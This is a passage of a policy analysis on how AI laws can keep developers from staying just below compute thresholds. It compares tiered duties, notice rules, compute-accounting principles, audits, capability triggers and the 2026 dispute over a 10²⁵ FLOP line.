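
It may be years before there are enough models near any compute threshold to show whether developers bunch below it. Legislators can still write rules that give developers less to gain from staying below a threshold, or fewer ways to do it. Other fields have tried many of these rules, with mixed results.

### Duties that rise in steps

A law can spread its duties over several thresholds, so that less begins at any one of them. In the ammonia example, crossing 10,000 pounds brought $30,000 of compliance costs. Suppose the law instead added $10,000 of duties at 10,000 pounds, another $10,000 at 15,000 and the rest at 20,000, with the same k and still 0.08 plants per pound. Each step would draw plants from a range of

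√(10,000/0.02) ≈ 707 pounds.

| | One threshold | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that stop just below a threshold | 98 | 170 |
| Largest cut by any one plant | 1,225 pounds | 707 pounds |
| Total cost of the duties avoided | $2.9 million | $1.7 million |

With steps, more plants bunch, but each avoids only a third as much regulation. The disadvantage is that a plant with 12,000 pounds now has only part of the safety programme, and some programmes are hard to divide. Steps don't remove the incentive to bunch, either. American banks, for example, bunched below both Dodd–Frank thresholds.

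The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that two Republican congressmen proposed in July 2026, sets requirements in steps for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The requirements vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

| Developer | Size over the previous 36 months, with affiliates | What the tier adds |
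|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework and a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The bill recalculates these totals every month. A company that moved some contracts from December to January would delay its new duties by about a month, not by a year as in California. The bill also counts spending however the company books it, so spreading a purchase over five years of accounts would not lower the total.

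*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomes the lack of a revenue minimum in the lowest tier. An earlier House draft would have let a rich lab with no revenue train frontier models without any obligations. The bill only partly fixes this, because the large tier requires both revenue and spending. A lab that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would still not have to publish a safety framework.

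### A basic duty and early notice

A light duty below the main threshold reduces the benefit of getting under it, and can show the regulator which companies are there. For chemicals, the general duty clause reduces the benefit but requires no filing, so it doesn't identify companies. Annual inventory reports do identify them, and led the EPA to the Maine potato plant. The EU's documentation duty, which starts at 10²³ FLOP, partly serves both purposes for models under 10²⁵ FLOP.

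The cost of a lower threshold falls mainly on firms that were never near the main one, as it probably did when the EPA lowered its reporting threshold for lead and thousands of small users had to report.

A narrower rule would require notice only from developers near the main threshold of 10²⁶, for example those above 5 × 10²⁵. If 15 models a year fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, as the forecasts for 2026 suggested, four or five of them would require notice. The notice threshold would also create a notch, but a small one. If a notice costs $3,000 to prepare and the main duties cost $3 million, the range of runs worth shrinking to avoid the notice is about a thirtieth as wide as the range worth shrinking to avoid the main duties, because the width grows with the square root of the cost and √1,000 ≈ 32.

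Notice would be most useful against reporting responses, because a developer that declared 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP could expect questions. It would also give analysts figures they lack from just below the threshold. Developers would probably object more to the loss of secrecy than to the paperwork, so the notices would have to be confidential.

### Counting planned capacity

Air permits count what a plant could emit, unless an enforceable limit prevents it. An AI law could likewise count what a developer's reserved chips could do. Suppose a developer reserves 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days. At their peak 16-bit speed they could perform

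30,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

At a realistic 35% of peak speed, the run would use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stay under the American threshold, but a capacity rule would still cover it. The developer could no longer avoid coverage by stopping early, by pausing with an unwritten plan to resume, or by underestimating how efficiently its chips would run.

The same rule would cover a company that reserved the chips only to answer customers' requests. An air regulator avoids this problem by writing a limit into the plant's permit, but AI regulators don't issue permits for training runs. Permits are also an imperfect precedent, since plants still cluster below the thresholds for potential to emit, and many may get below them by accepting a limit that hardly changes how they run.

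The 2023 executive order is a closer precedent. Heim and Koessler point out that it required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed as well as on large training runs. The order did not last long enough to provide much experience.

### Adding up companies and models

Counting affiliates together prevents splitting between companies if the law defines "affiliate" soundly. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. That is probably a drafting slip, but companies could still exploit it, as Japanese companies found ways around a test written specifically to stop splitting.

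It is hard to decide which AI models to count together. A rule that added up the training compute of all a developer's models would put two models of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each over the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, but it would do the same to twelve unrelated models of 10²⁴ FLOP each. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, note that two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning, and that policymakers may therefore prefer to regulate the developer or a whole family of models.

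Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, would leave developers somewhat less room below a threshold. A developer that met its size and compute tests would have to publish a risk report every six months on all the models it offers to customers. It could not keep a model out of the report by training it with slightly less compute than the threshold. The drawback is that the report would also cover some models that nobody is concerned about.

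### Seven principles for counting

Casper and colleagues mainly discuss what to include when counting a project's compute. They propose seven principles, which the table applies to the hypothetical project near the EU threshold. That project used 11.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in all, including 8.5 × 10²⁴ for pre-training, 0.9 × 10²⁴ for failed experiments and 0.3 × 10²⁴ for evaluations and safety tests.

| Principle | What it would change |
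|---|---|
| Count everything the developer spent on the project | Adds the 0.9 for failed experiments. In the earlier distillation example, adding the teacher's training takes the student from 1.15 × 10²⁵ to 3.55 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Leave out open resources that others provide free | A project built on another company's free model omits that model's training |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Removes as much of the 0.3 for testing as had no other purpose |
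| Allow reasonable estimates | At the 2024 price of compute, $500,000 of answers from another company's model would count as about 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Require an itemised report that others can audit | Leaves the total alone but shows an inspector what the developer called a failed experiment |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, each sufficient alone | Covers a developer that replaces synthetic data with expensive human writing to save compute |
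| Update the thresholds and standards regularly | Can change both the line and what counts towards it, perhaps every three to six months |

The first principle would close the most loopholes. It even covers the multiplications by zero that some training methods perform, because the hardware carries them out and they often help the model. Casper and colleagues contrast it with the approach of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose guidelines would leave out recomputations and abandoned branches of a project.

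Their example of a narrow count is DeepSeek-V3, which its developer said cost less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, the DeepSeek model whose outputs helped train V3. They conclude that the true cost was much greater, but this is uncertain. DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3's own base model, and that stage was fairly cheap for the related R1-Zero. The figure also left out failed experiments and earlier research, which may have cost more than R1.

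The exemption for free resources needs an exception for a developer's own recent releases. Without one, the hypothetical developer could publish its pre-trained model, start a new project from the published copy and leave 8.5 of its units out of the count. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released in, for example, the six months before the new project began. This would also close the gap that the EU guidelines leave for synthetic data a provider publishes itself. A developer could avoid the rule by waiting seven months, but in a fast-moving market the delay might cost more than complying with the duties.

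Excluding safety work is meant to prevent an extra safety test from pushing a developer over the threshold. Because developers can describe ordinary improvements as safety work, Casper and colleagues would require a justification that an auditor can check. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's size tests count spending on security and evaluation in full.

Passing either the cost or the compute threshold should be enough to trigger the duties. Under Casper and colleagues' version, a developer would have to reduce both cost and compute to avoid the duties, whereas California's failed SB 1047 required a model to pass both thresholds, which would have let a developer avoid them by reducing either one.

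Heim and Koessler disagree about what to include. They would count only pre-training, because the research linking compute to performance concerns that stage, because later training is usually about 1% of it, and because companies fine-tune the same model again and again. With a line at 10, the four methods divide on the same project:

| Method | Total, 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler, pre-training only | 8.5 |
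| American state laws, narrowest reading | 9.3 |
| European Commission | 10.5 |
| Casper and colleagues, leaving out all the tests | 11.4 |

The argument that training after pre-training uses little compute is much less convincing now that companies do so much reinforcement learning. But counting this later training doesn't solve the problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute. A method that adds 1% to the count while multiplying effective compute by five will barely change a developer's total.

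### Independent checks of the count

A good accounting standard does little if nobody inspects the accounts, as with the headcounts on French tax forms. Outside checks are the most direct answer to reporting responses, but India's experience suggests that who does the checking also matters.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving auditors access to training processes and to records of how a company allocates its compute, which they would need in order to check a compute total. It describes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. For now, an auditor could probably catch a careless omission but not a well-planned one.

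A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to go further and place evaluators inside the companies, and he reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic has started doing this voluntarily. An evaluator with an employee's access could notice a training run that ended oddly close to a threshold. However, companies just under the threshold need this check most, and audit duties such as Illinois's apply only above it.

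Data-centre operators could check a developer's compute count without its cooperation, but a rule requiring them to do so may have its own threshold. Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* discusses the part of SB 1047 that would have made operators identify customers buying enough compute to train a covered model. A developer could split a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP across four data centres, so that each handled only 3 × 10²⁵. An office could add up the pieces only if the operators all reported to it and included smaller customers.

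### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler conclude that because compute is a crude measure of risk, it should only determine which models to examine further. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. They would allow some precautions to begin at the threshold, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

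This arrangement also reduces bunching. If crossing the line brings only a notification and a set of tests instead of the whole programme, developers have less reason to stay below it. The expensive duties depend on what the model can do, which a developer cannot change by trimming the training run by a few per cent.

One objection is that the filter catches harmless models. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation calls the resulting paperwork a compliance tax and says there is no strong technical basis for the 10²⁶ threshold, which the 2023 order adopted before any model on the market had reached it. Heim and Koessler have a fairly good answer, since the developer of a harmless model caught by the filter only has to give notice and evaluate the model. That answer fails if a legislature imposes the full set of duties on every model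 above the compute threshold.

Their proposal works less well for capable models below the threshold, because only models above it reach the tests. *Beyond FLOPs*, by JOLT Digest (2026), warns that more efficient training may make such thresholds irrelevant to regulators' goals. Hyperdimensional gives the example of GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months after its release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on some important tests. The Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP are a more recent example.

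A regulator could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but the falling price of compute is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler list both considerations and do not claim to know which should take priority. If models above the threshold face only light duties, that is a reason to set it low, because covering too many models would waste some effort but setting it too high would miss the models the law is meant to cover.

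### Designating models below the line

The Commission can designate models under 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU can deal individually with a model that the threshold misses. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission must consider, including parameters, training data, test results and number of users. The power to designate works against all three kinds of response, because a developer below the threshold cannot be sure of staying exempt.

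How much this power deters bunching depends on how often the Commission would use it. If a model just under the threshold has a chance p of designation, its developer can expect to save (1 − p)F by staying there, and the range of training runs worth shrinking is √(1 − p) times as wide as it would be without the power. The range is half as wide if the chance is 75% but still 97% as wide if it is 5%, so a power that the Commission hardly ever uses would change little.

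Discretion also has drawbacks. A developer cannot plan around it, and the regulator has to find the model and defend its decision, much as the EPA does under the general duty clause.

American law gives regulators no equivalent power over AI models. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the Commission can also change the EU's thresholds itself, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise its compute and size thresholds but not lower them. If training became ten times more efficient, the regulator could not use that provision to cover the dangerous models that then fell below 10²⁶.

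### Capability tests as a second trigger

A law could instead apply to any model that shows dangerous abilities in testing, regardless of its compute. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, write a capability-based definition. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Such a threshold would cover distilled models, and developers would gain nothing by counting compute narrowly.

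Using a capability threshold would also improve the real responses. Developers can get under a compute threshold without removing anything dangerous, whereas removing a model's knowledge of biological weapons to get under a capability threshold is the kind of change the law is meant to produce.

Developers could still choose how hard to test. Suppose the duties begin when a model solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and that it has a 10% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. Allowed six attempts at each, it will on average solve

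1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%,

and allowed seven, 52%. A developer that stops at six stays under the line with a test that looks perfectly respectable. It could also withhold tools from the model or use a version that has not finished training. Testing later works too. If the duties begin only after a bad result, a company that postpones the test until three months after release gains three months without them. Some may prefer not to test at all.

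The law can set the date of the test, the number of attempts and the tools, and can prevent developers from choosing their own tester. Anthropic proposes that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases, because companies might otherwise look for the most lenient. Much of what such testing requires does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework that OpenAI proposed that year and found that the framework's plan to override state laws was far more developed than its measurement methods, threshold definitions or institutions for assessing models.

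Capability tests work better as a second trigger alongside a compute threshold than as the only trigger, because nobody can run them until a model exists. A developer can estimate compute before training begins.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed lowering the American compute threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵ FLOP, but only for large developers. The obligations would apply to a company that develops models above that threshold and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover labs that spend heavily but have no sales, which California's revenue test misses.

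In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the bill. On 30 November he added that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was about 100 times below the 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models, and that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

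The developers in the next table are hypothetical. It compares a line at 10²⁶ alone, a line at 10²⁵ alone and Anthropic's June proposal.

| Developer | Over 10²⁶ alone | Over 10²⁵ alone | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with $20m in AI revenue and $100m in research spending, largest model 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No | Yes | No |
| Startup with $60m in AI revenue and $400m in research spending, largest model 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | No |
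| Lab with no revenue and $2bn in research spending, largest model 5 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Company with $2bn in AI revenue, largest model 9 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Company with $2bn in AI revenue, largest model 9 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No |

Sacks's objection is strong against a line at 10²⁵ alone. It is much weaker against the June proposal, which would exempt both startups, including one that already has basic duties under California law. Sacks was criticising the October draft, but if that draft kept the same size test, it would cover startups only once they grew large. The comparison with 10²⁷ also needs qualifying, because Anthropic said four days later that most of its models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶.

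Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. A bill with a low threshold and light duties can cover more companies but require less of them.

Lowering the line would not remove the notch, as the last row of the table shows. It would move the place where bunching can happen and change who is near it:

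| | Line at 10²⁶ | Line at 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Models above it at the end of 2026, as forecast in 2025 | 24 (12–38) | 77 (51–119) |
| New models a year that would be up to 20% above it | About 1 | About 1 |
| Compute cost of a run at the line, 2024 prices | $104 million | $10.4 million |
| Assumed compliance cost of $3 million as a share of that | 3% | 29% |

The second row comes from spreading 15 models a year evenly over each tenfold range on a logarithmic scale. Developers would be tempted to stop about as many models short of either line, but at 10²⁵ the duties would take up a much larger part of a small developer's budget. With Anthropic's size test, the duties would cost a covered company at most 0.6% of its AI revenue or 0.3% of its research spending. A growing company with, say, $490 million in AI revenue would then be more tempted to stay below the size test than below the compute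 line.

Most American bills with a compute threshold set it at 10²⁶. The Center for Data Innovation reports that the draft Great American AI Act uses the same threshold as the state laws, and the FRONTIER Act used it in July. By early December, Congress was discussing three frontier AI bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills' powers but not their thresholds. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. A separate Senate bill, described in King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, would give the National Security Agency access to covered models.

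The laws that states have passed so far require less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed while those closer to existing industry practice became law. Requiring approval before release would make crossing a threshold much more expensive. If waiting for approval cost a developer $24 million in delayed sales, on top of $3 million for compliance, F would be nine times as large and the range of training runs worth shrinking would be three times as wide.
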